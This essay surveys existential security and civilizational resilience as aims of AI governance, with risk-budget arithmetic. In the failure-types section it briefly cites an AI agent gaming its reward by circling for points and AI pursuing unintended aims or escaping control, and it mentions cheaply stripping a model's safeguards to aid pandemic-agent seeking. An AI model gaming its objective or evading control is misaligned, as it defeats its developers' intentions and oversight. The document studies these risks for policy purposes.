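# Existential security and civilizational resilience as goals for transformative AI policy

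## What existential security and civilizational resilience mean

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of permanently losing humanity's future is low and stays low. Civilizational resilience is a society's capacity to withstand a shock, keep its essential functions, recover and adapt. The idea of existential security comes mainly from philosophers who study human extinction and similar disasters, while civilizational resilience grew out of research on how communities, infrastructure and economies cope with disruption. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy have adopted both as aims, and some propose existential security as the overall goal of AI governance. These aims appeal partly because people can share them while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

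### Existential catastrophe and existential risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the book, also titled *The Precipice* (2020), Ord calls a catastrophe existential if it destroys humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Ord takes humanity's potential to be the value of the best futures that people could still realistically bring about through their choices. An existential catastrophe removes almost all of that value for good.

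Ord names three forms of existential catastrophe. Extinction leaves only the future that unfolds without human choices. Unrecoverable collapse leaves survivors who can never rebuild civilization. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives in a terrible condition that nobody can change, for example under a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world.

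A very high death toll is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and perhaps a tenth of the world's population, yet European civilization did not collapse. Ord counts it as a possible global catastrophe but not an existential risk. An existential catastrophe could also, in principle, hurt nobody alive at the time, for instance if the last generation left no successors and died painlessly of old age, though Ord thinks almost every realistic case would be terrible for the people in it.

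Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same test of permanence to AI, with a slightly different list: human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. Disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over where civilization goes and have no realistic way to regain it. It only partly overlaps with Ord's dystopia, because disempowered people might be healthy and rich. Whether a comfortable loss of control destroys humanity's potential depends on what the new controllers do and on how much one values human choice for its own sake. Sienicki and Sienicki also define extinction as the disappearance of all living *Homo sapiens*, whereas Ord uses "humanity" more broadly. For him it can include descendants of another kind, even digital ones, provided they could fulfil the potential that humans have now.

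Permanence also limits the evidence available. People usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it and studying what went wrong, but as Ord pointed out to Fitch, nobody gets a second attempt after an existential catastrophe. Policymakers therefore have to rely on probability judgements drawn from indirect evidence, and Ord grants that such judgements can lead institutions to overreact. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that showing AI could cause severe disruption is not enough to show it could cause extinction, because that also requires explaining why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

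### Ord's account of existential security

In *The Precipice*, Ord describes existential security as a place of safety where existential risk is low and stays low. He does not ask for zero risk, which is impossible to reach and might be harmful to pursue. But he shows that even a small risk, if it recurs every century, eventually makes catastrophe close to certain. Existential security therefore requires keeping the total risk over all future time low, not just the risk in a single decade.

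Ord divides the task into two strands. The first is preserving humanity's potential by escaping immediate danger, through direct work on the most pressing risks and near-term changes to norms and institutions. The second is protecting that potential with lasting safeguards, so that later generations deal with new risks as soon as they appear or avoid them altogether. Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire and protecting to making changes so that fire is never again a serious threat. In AI policy, blocking the release of one dangerous system would belong to the first strand, while creating a competent inspectorate that could deal with technologies not yet invented would belong to the second. People can work on both at once, and neither requires foreseeing every future danger.

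Existential security is urgent because, in Ord's view, the present level of risk cannot last. He calls the current era "the precipice" and dates its start to nuclear weapons, which first raised the risk from human activity above the natural background. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he argues that such a period ends when humanity either fails or reduces the risk. How long the period can last depends on the level of risk. Ord's own estimate of one in six for this century allows only a handful of centuries, though he concedes that with a risk of one per cent it could last a very long time.

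Existential security is the first phase of a three-phase strategy. The second is the Long Reflection, an extended public discussion of what humanity should do with its potential, and the third is achieving that potential. The reasoning for this order is that a civilization in danger has to act quickly, whereas a secure one can take centuries over questions such as whether to alter human bodies or how to govern settlements on other planets. Ord told Fitch that a mistake on those questions could still squander part of humanity's potential, so security makes a good future possible but does not guarantee it.

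The idea predates the book. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), the philosopher William MacAskill described a long reflection that would begin once extinction risk was "basically zero". Later that year, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he called this starting point a position of "existential security". His version is narrower than Ord's because it covers only extinction, and stricter because it requires almost no risk at all. He also thought it very unlikely that history would follow such an orderly plan.

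In *Existential Security*, published the same year as Ord's book, Sears (2020) uses the term in a different sense, for a framework of security policy that rivals "national security" and "human security". Each framework has a referent object, meaning the thing that policy is supposed to protect. In national security this is the state, while in Sears's framework it is humankind, which faces human-made threats that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to extinction. Sears warns that governments could make these threats worse by treating them as matters of national security.

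Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, trace the framework to securitisation theory in international relations, which holds that claims that something valued faces a threat to its survival serve to justify exceptional measures. They fear that a global security elite, acting within existing hierarchies, would get to define "humanity" and choose the measures taken in its name. They also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and looming, while a risk may be distant and uncertain, and a government that answers every risk with emergency powers may never find a reason to give them up.

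These objections apply most directly to Sears's sense. Ord's sense is the better candidate for a policy goal because it refers to a result, a lasting low level of risk, and leaves open how to reach it. The objections still partly apply, since a government could pursue that result by the means Hobson and Corry fear.

### Civilizational resilience

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) reviews disaster research on resilience in order to apply it to AI. It cites a definition of societal resilience as the ability of a community or social group, a smaller unit than a civilization, to cope with external stresses. Researchers often divide this ability into three capacities. Coping capacity is the short-term ability to absorb a disruption, respond and recover. Adaptive capacity is the longer-term ability to plan for future trouble and adjust to it. Transformative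 capacity is the ability to change the system itself, including its basic institutions, when the old arrangement no longer works.

Vulnerability, which is distinct from resilience, refers to the background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm from a given hazard. For cyberattacks, Gandhi and colleagues suggest measuring vulnerability by how heavily a country relies on digital services. They suggest measuring coping capacity by factors such as the supply of security professionals and how quickly organisations install software fixes, and adaptive capacity by the training of future specialists and the adoption of security standards. A rich, heavily digital country may therefore be both very vulnerable and very resilient. The distinction between vulnerability and resilience is not perfectly clean. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm a society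 would suffer if it made no meaningful response, but rejected this definition because that harm would be hard to measure.

The three capacities can also conflict. Coping tends to preserve the existing system, while adaptation and transformation may require people to replace parts of it. For example, a labour market that returned to its old structure after every wave of automation would be coping well, even though a different structure might be better.

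A flooded town can draw on food, money and engineers from elsewhere, but a civilization has no outside helper, so whatever it needs for recovery must survive somewhere inside it. Its size offers some protection because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, people are widely dispersed and live in differing circumstances, which leaves room for some of them to adapt after a severe disruption. A shared technology can cancel that advantage by making distant places fail in the same way at the same time. A food and water security expert interviewed for *Expert Assessment* (2025), a work on AI's environmental risks, said that over-reliance on any one farming technique lowers resilience, while a variety of crops, tools and methods raises it.

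Recovery also means something different for a civilization than for a town. A town has recovered when the water runs and the schools open. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's test, a civilization need not regain today's institutions and technologies, but it must retain, or be able to restore, enough capacity for a viable human future.

Definitions of AI resilience differ on whether it includes preventing shocks from AI. In *Nora Ammann (ARIA)*, a call for research fellows, Nora Ammann of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency describes it as civilization's ability to withstand such shocks, adapt to them and recover. A summary of a talk by Ammann, *Building Resilience for the Age of Intelligence*, adds the ability to prevent them. The narrower definition is easier to work with, because one that includes prevention covers nearly everything a safety policy might do.

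### How security and resilience relate

Existential security is a state of the world, and civilizational resilience is a capacity that helps bring about and maintain that state. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sudden disaster as a chain of events: a hazardous process involving AI has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, recovery fails, and the outcome becomes permanent. Prevention mostly acts on the early steps, while resilience acts on the later ones by limiting the spread and keeping recovery possible. The same institutions may serve both purposes, so an attack that disables a government's emergency services might weaken both prevention and recovery.

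An existential catastrophe can also begin with a gradual loss of resilience. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how many moderate disruptions from AI could accumulate and weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust, until a modest shock sets off failures that spread between systems and cause irreversible collapse. A society that had not been weakened would have absorbed the same shock. The research organisation RAND likewise expects resilience to matter more as AI risk becomes more severe, more systemic and more able to spread.

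A society can still have either one without the other. A country or world might recover quickly from epidemics, blackouts and financial crises but keep building weapons that could kill everyone at once. It would be resilient but insecure, because nobody would survive to recover if those weapons were used. A world with fragile supply chains and poor emergency services could be secure without being resilient if it faced almost no serious hazards, now or in the future, though the people living there might not be able to know this.

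Resilience can work against existential security. A global tyranny that withstood every revolt and economic crisis would be highly resilient, and that resilience would keep humanity from recovering. Civilizational resilience is a worthwhile goal only if what recovers includes people's ability to correct and replace their institutions.

### Transformative AI and four kinds of failure

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition refers to effects, so the AI need not resemble a human mind, and a collection of specialised systems could qualify. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also compares AI to the industrial revolution, treating it as a general-purpose technology that reorganises economies and reshapes work. It then compares AI to nuclear weapons because of the small chance of irreversible disaster.

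The failures that could turn such a change into an existential catastrophe fall roughly into four kinds. One is agentic failure, in which AI systems cause harm by pursuing aims their developers or users did not intend. This includes people losing control of the systems. MacAskill gave a harmless, small-scale example in a conversation with the Future of Life Institute. A program told to score as many points as possible in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of winning the race.

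A systemic failure arises from the way many AI systems, firms and institutions interact, with no single system at fault. For example, if most banks adopt similar trading programs, each sensible by itself, a fall in prices could lead all the programs to sell at once and cause a crash. A regulator could not prevent this by switching off any one program.

Lock-in is a state of values, institutions or power that becomes very hard to reverse. MacAskill's example is a society that can make AI systems perfectly obedient, tells them to work out what is right and act on it, and so gives up its own chance to reconsider. MacAskill called this reckless even if moral questions have true answers.

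Social degradation is a gradual decline in the shared knowledge, trust, skills and cohesion that a society needs to govern itself. It can begin locally. *Expert Assessment* warns that AI use can erode the local knowledge that communities and the ecosystems they manage depend on. For example, if the farmers in a district let software make their planting decisions, a generation later nobody there may be able to tell when the software is wrong.

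The four overlap, partly because they do not all describe the same stage of events. Agentic and systemic failures are ways for harm to begin, while lock-in is a condition in which harm, or merely a bad choice, becomes permanent. All four could occur together if citizens lost the skill to check official claims, competing firms handed decisions to AI systems faster than anyone could review them, some of those systems pursued the wrong aims, and the resulting arrangement proved impossible to undo. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate a probability for each kind and add the four together as if they were separate events.

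This list has no separate category for deliberate misuse, although most other classifications have one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects several of them. One groups the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks; another into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI; a third omits misuse and lists misalignment, single points of failure and over-reliance. A separate category is useful to police forces and to companies that screen their customers, because it identifies people to stop. It is less useful for understanding what goes wrong afterwards, since misuse can lead to any of the four kinds of failure. A criminal may release an AI agent and then lose control of it, an attack on one company may cascade through many others, and a propagandist may wear down public trust. A would-be dictator may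 use obedient AI to take power and keep it, in which case the technology might work exactly as its user intended.

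## Choosing the goal: survival, open options or a better future

### Existential security as the aim of AI governance

The research organisation Convergence Analysis argues that existential security should be the central goal of AI governance. People in the field usually describe their work as preventing harms such as loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Convergence would instead start by describing a safe end state and then look for ways to reach it. Its reasons are that a positive goal guides action better than a list of dangers, and that any existential risk that stays above a negligible level will eventually lead to catastrophe.

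Convergence explains the first reason with an analogy from chess. Beginners often fall into opening traps, and many find it easier to learn the London system, an arrangement of pieces they can set up without thinking much about the opponent's replies, than to study each trap separately. Similarly, a shared end state might spare policymakers from handling each threat in isolation and stop them from choosing a remedy for one danger that makes another worse.

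Policies are sometimes easier to judge against a positive goal, such as security, than against the goal of avoiding a disaster. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a policy that aimed only to avoid nuclear war would count as a success so far. But Convergence argues that the world is not secure from nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only while the leaders of nuclear states behave rationally. An official who asks whether the world is secure is more likely to notice this weakness than one who only checks whether a disaster has happened.

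The chess analogy is limited because the London system tells a player where to put the pieces, whereas existential security is only a result. People who want that result can still hinder each other by pursuing it in different ways. Convergence compares three routes: a moratorium on advanced AI, a single well-controlled AI that enforces safety, and faster development of defensive technology. Someone who favours the single AI may see work on defensive technology as a hindrance. Convergence therefore asks organisations to state their theory of victory, meaning a description of a secure end state and a plausible strategy for reaching it. It also suggests favouring measures that help several routes at once, such as raising public awareness. Policymakers would still need the list of dangers to check whether an end state was secure.

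The second reason is Ord's point about risks that recur every century, and the arithmetic is correct. But Convergence does not quite require a plan to ensure survival forever, which no plan could do. It requires the risk to stay negligible for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully, and it suggests an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The lower end of that range is surprisingly lenient. If AI posed a one-in-six risk every century, civilization would last six centuries on average, but few people would call that risk negligible.

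The arithmetic shows that humanity needs existential security, but not that humanity can achieve it. A summary of David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* raises doubts about common reasons for expecting the risk to fall. One economic model predicts a decline, but it assumes that consumption drives the risk, when new technology is the more plausible source. Settling other planets would protect against some disasters, though probably not against bioterrorism or misaligned AI. If the risk will stay high whatever people do, making this century safer adds less to humanity's expected future than it seems to.

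Convergence adds that a secure end state must preserve optionality, the ability of later people to choose among many futures. A safe world that was dystopian or permanently mediocre would not meet this condition.

### Why obedient AI may not be enough

Many AI safety researchers pursue alignment, the narrower goal of making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Nielsen (2025) argues that alignment is at best a subsidiary goal. Nielsen thinks the main danger of artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task) is the power it would confer, whether people or the systems themselves use that power.

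Nielsen begins by observing that a deep understanding of nature serves both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and helped modern medicine, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that greatly sped up science might therefore discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could kill everyone or nearly everyone. Nobody knows whether one exists. One of his candidates is mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists who had been working towards mirror life recently abandoned the work and published a warning about it.

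Developers can train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects this protection to be unstable. Armed forces, open-source groups and others will want systems with fewer restrictions, and they can build them with the same techniques. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who needed only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. A few people would want that help. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, and according to one historian, the police found that the cult had enough sarin to kill over four million people.

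Nielsen also believes that alignment research brings superintelligence closer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, began as alignment research. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped set off a race between AI companies. Nielsen would rather see people work on governance and defence outside those companies. He compares the problem to fire safety, which requires more than safer matches. In 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire.

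The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replies that if one superintelligence comes to dominate all the others, everything will depend on whether it is aligned. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that companies will fund it anyway because customers want well-behaved products. He also considers the objection that institutions have always adapted. Someone in 5000 BCE, told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, would have predicted ruin, yet people developed the rule of law and democracy. Nielsen accepts this history but thinks it foolish to assume that governance will improve fast enough this time.

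The claim that alignment is not sufficient requires only the modest assumptions that some people will want to do great harm, that some of them will get unrestricted systems, and that defence will not always keep up. Nielsen's further claim, that most additional alignment work makes matters worse, is less certain. It depends on how much the work speeds up AI and whether companies would have done it anyway, and he says he hopes he is wrong. The first claim alone favours existential security over alignment as the overall goal, because a world full of obedient AI systems could still be very dangerous.

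### Maxipok and the assumption behind it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Assadi reject this rule, called Maxipok, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought.

They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for the action and b for a baseline in which one wastes the opportunity to act. Then:

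Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures without a catastrophe. People who follow Maxipok consider only the first.

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the difference with an imaginary choice about whether to create a strong world government. Terrorists have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, which would lower the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. If the future without the world government is worth 1, the lower extinction risk adds 0.01 and the lower value of civilization subtracts 0.05. The world government would do net harm of 0.04, but under Maxipok people should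 still create it.

Maxipok would still be a good rule if the second term were always small. It would be small if nearly all possible futures were either near-best or near-worthless, whatever people did. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

One argument is that any reasonably good civilization will gradually find out what is valuable and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments. Very rich people may satisfy their selfish wants and spend the rest of their wealth on moral causes, but they could choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

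Another argument is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. This has some intuitive appeal, since few people would give up a guaranteed happy society of a hundred billion people for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But suffering does not seem to have a matching limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. If only goodness has a limit, bad futures can still differ greatly in value, and a small chance of an enormous hell could even make human survival bad in expectation.

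The last argument is that the best uses of resources may be so much better than all others that any future without them is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But when the pair informally asked people whether they would accept a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, most people refused.

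Even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, different groups might divide up the future's resources and only some might use their share well, so the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the maximum. MacAskill and Assadi also reject the view that only extinction has lasting effects. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They would therefore widen the goal from reducing existential risk to tackling "grand challenges", decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

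One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, so counterexamples do not refute it. The same reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most kinds of lock-in that lead away from the best futures would destroy over 90% of the value and so count as existential catastrophes. Another reader thought that dividing resources among a vast number of groups might support Dichotomy, because good and bad uses would average out to similar totals and the main task would be to survive until the division. This argument works only if the groups' choices are largely independent. If they all relied on AI systems with the same values, a mistake in those values would not average out.

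The same discussion offers a practical reply, which is probably the most important one for governments. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. Avoiding catastrophe is therefore an easier goal to share. However, the world government example shows that a measure can reduce existential risk and still do harm overall. Convergence's condition that a secure world must keep its options open would probably rule that measure out, so existential security with this condition is a safer aim than Maxipok.

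### Survival multiplied by flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) offers a simple model for comparing work on survival with work on the quality of the future. In this model, the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. S, or surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, or flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

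Suppose that S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's view. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible, while S stayed at 80%, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these numbers, poor futures are a problem 36 times as large as existential risk this century. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing that risk.

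Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, gives a range of other values that MacAskill and his co-author consider reasonable. The results vary enormously:

| Surviving (S) | Flourishing (F) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
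| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

Flourishing offers the larger gain whenever S is greater than F. MacAskill told a reader of his series summary, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, that if F is 10%, this holds as long as existential risk this century is below 90%. He added that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises.

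The supplement also suggests that the worlds rescued from catastrophe tend to be those with poorer prospects of flourishing. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and flourishing at 1%. Expected flourishing is then 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, so expected flourishing is only 1.9%. The numbers are invented, but the example gives a reason to improve institutions as well as to block individual dangers.

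MacAskill regards tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring, as the weakest part of his case. He gives work on flourishing only roughly the same priority as work on survival, despite the ratios in the table. Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that work on flourishing is tractable. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, whereas rules on AI rights or space settlement may require international agreement. People living now might also oppose changes that mainly benefit later generations, and new fields of research may develop too slowly to matter before superintelligence arrives.

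In the discussion under MacAskill's summary, Ben West objected that few measures reliably make the future better. Giving digital beings legal rights might protect them from abuse, but if they greatly outnumbered people, it could take control away from humanity almost at once. Preventing extinction looks more dependable. MacAskill agreed that any particular attempt to promote flourishing might not be robust. Rohin Shah questioned MacAskill's assumption that most people's strong wish to survive will lead society to deal with existential risk. MacAskill had written that a high risk would require a major failure of rationality, and Shah replied that such failures are normal when success requires foresight.

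Others propose securing survival first and leaving flourishing for later. In a reply on Forethought's newsletter, MacAskill partly accepts this argument, provided that people will actually take up the neglected work later, but he thinks it is generally overstated. Some opportunities may close early, for instance if governments settle the legal status of AI systems before anyone has thought carefully about it.

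Another limitation is that the model holds the chance of surviving after this century constant, although lasting safeguards are half of what Ord means by existential security. A high later risk would reduce the value of work on S and on F equally, so it would not change the ratios. But the model leaves out the possibility that reducing this later risk is better than working on either S or F. The measures that would reduce it, such as wiser and more reflective institutions, may also be among the best ways to promote flourishing.

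### Viatopia as an intermediate aim

In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes an intermediate aim that he calls viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He does not conclude that governments should design an ideal society. He thinks a society can prepare for a future it has not yet chosen, much as a teenager can see the value of a good education before choosing a career.

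Viatopia is a middle way between two older approaches. Utopians try to describe the ideal society and build it, but later generations have usually found their designs repellent. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill admires much of Popper's approach but doubts it can cope with the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once and people will have to decide which matter most. They will need some idea of where society should head to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to improve security.

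MacAskill describes what viatopia might contain by adapting the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", the things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, including open options, public debate in which better arguments tend to win, and enough stability to protect these arrangements. The long reflection, which he and Ord have promoted, is one possible form of viatopia, but viatopia need not last long, since superintelligent help might make the reflection quick.

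MacAskill defines viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. No government could measure this, because it would have to know how good the best outcome was. The list of viatopia's ingredients is much more usable, although some of them can conflict. For example, arrangements stable enough to resist being overturned may also resist correction. One reader objected that people who cannot agree on anything important are unlikely to agree on a plan for viatopia. This objection is weaker for ingredients that people with opposed aims all want, such as avoiding war, than for the design of public debate. Viatopia and Convergence's account of a secure world both include low catastrophic risk and open options, so in practice the two aims differ mainly in how much else they include.

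### The cost of not building transformative AI

A goal of avoiding danger may neglect what people lose through caution. Some longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, argue that failing to develop transformative AI could itself be an existential catastrophe. In their view, a civilization without it would probably stagnate. Its people might survive for a long time, but they would never settle other star systems or master biology, and they would remain exposed to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. If humanity's potential is as large as longtermists suppose, achieving only a tiny fraction of it would be almost as great a loss as extinction.

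This argument applies to a permanent failure, not to a delay. A civilization that waits fifty years and then builds the technology safely gives up very little of a future that could last millions of years. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, if all possible future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. The argument about permanent failure is still a reason to avoid a ban that nobody could ever lift.

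Delay looks much more costly if one counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it could hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once with a probability x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if:

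(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the promised lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would fall to about 33%.

Bostrom does not treat 97% as a sensible target. In his models where people can wait while safety research continues, the best plan is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The delays are longer if people value each extra year of life less than the one before. Most people seem to, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes more moderately that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, given the other dangers it faces. Selfish decision-makers would accept more risk, however,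 so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner and might not always make the world safer.

Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Replying to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would endorse the perspective of existing people only as one part of a fuller view, not as the correct one overall. That concession matters because existential security is mainly about protecting a future that contains far more people than are alive today. But existing people have a legitimate claim too, and anyone who proposes a delay should be able to say how much risk it removes and how many people will die of curable conditions in the meantime.

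### Accountability for AI in use now

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) question this way of choosing goals in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists reason about them. In their view, longtermists treat superintelligence as inevitable, which shifts public debate from whether anyone should build it to how to align it. They also argue that estimates of AI risk are personal judgements expressed as probabilities, and that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future lives makes it outweigh any present injustice. They add that a focus on extinction lets companies appear responsible while they avoid answering for harms they already cause, even though the concern looks neutral because everybody opposes extinction.

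AlgorithmWatch would put rights and democratic control first. It develops assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and it investigates data centres, discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI. It also tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation and found that the safeguards failed to recognise and protect regional candidates in Germany.

The charge of false precision has some force against the models above. In the survival and flourishing model, estimates its supporters consider reasonable give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, so the model can hardly be used to decide how to divide a budget. The charge of inevitability applies less well, because Convergence includes a moratorium among its routes and Nielsen recommends working towards a pause or slowdown. Concern about extinction also does not depend on enormous numbers of future people. Forethought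 uses the value the US government puts on its citizens' lives to estimate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all.

Loi and colleagues also describe how present harms could become existential. Human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and states that cannot cooperate cannot deal with threats to their survival. They consider this about as plausible as catastrophe from misaligned AI, though they grant that the claim that longtermists neglect such pathways needs empirical research. If they are right, a government that wants existential security has a strong reason to support courts, regulators and investigative journalists now.

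The two approaches still differ when safety and rights conflict. MacAskill and Assadi oppose the imaginary world government because it would harm the future more than removing the extinction risk would help, so they would accept it if that risk were 10% instead of 1%. Someone who thinks no benefit can outweigh a violation of basic rights might refuse it even then.

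## How low the risk must be, and for how long

A government that aims for existential security has to decide how low the risk must be and for how long. Both decisions depend on the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in one period, given that none has happened before.

### The survival formula

Let h₁ be the hazard rate in the first century, h₂ the rate in the second, and so on. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − h₁ and, if it does, survives the second with probability 1 − h₂. The chance of surviving n centuries is therefore:

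Sₙ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

If the hazard rate stays constant at h, the probability of surviving n periods is (1 − h)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small h is. In Ord's example, where the risk is 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. Its chance of lasting 100 centuries is only 37%, because a few very long runs pull up the average. The period matters as much as the percentage, since a risk of 1% per year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within 100 years.

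Ord then supposes that the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. In that case, the chance of surviving forever is about 90.46%.

The two cases differ in whether the hazards have a finite sum. For small h, 1 − h is very close to e^(−h), so the product is close to e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. Ord's falling hazards add up to 10%, and e^(−0.1) is 90.48%, almost exactly his answer. With a constant hazard, the sum grows without limit, so the chance of survival falls to zero. In general, as long as no single hazard is 100%, the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the hazards add up to a finite number. This holds even without the approximation, because −ln(1 − h) is never smaller than h and, for hazards up to 50%, never larger than 1.4h, so its sum is finite exactly when the sum of the hazards is.

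The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a continuous version of this formula, which replaces the sum with the area under a graph of the hazard rate. They call this area cumulative risk. They also show that a falling hazard rate may not be enough to prevent catastrophe. If the risk is 1% in the first century, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum still grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually.

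But "eventually" can be a very long time. On that schedule, humanity would still have an 85% chance of surviving for a billion years. Hazards of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on have a finite sum but leave only a 29% chance of surviving forever. A constant hazard of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to a 1% risk over a trillion years. For policy, the total risk over a long but finite period matters more than whether the infinite sum converges.

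Uncertainty about the hazard rate also changes the estimated chance of survival. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Putting the average, about 5%, into the formula gives a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 centuries. The correct figure is 45%, because humanity would very probably survive if the lower rate is correct. Analysts should therefore calculate survival separately for each hazard rate they consider possible and then average the results.

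### Setting a risk budget

Ord suggests treating existential risk as a budget for humanity's entire future, which each generation should use sparingly. The same method works for a shorter period. If a society will accept a 10% chance of existential catastrophe over the next 1,000 years, a constant yearly hazard h must satisfy (1 − h)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9, so h is about 0.0105%, or one in 9,500. Ord's estimate of one in six for this century is equivalent to about 0.18% per year, which would use up the thousand-year budget in 58 years.

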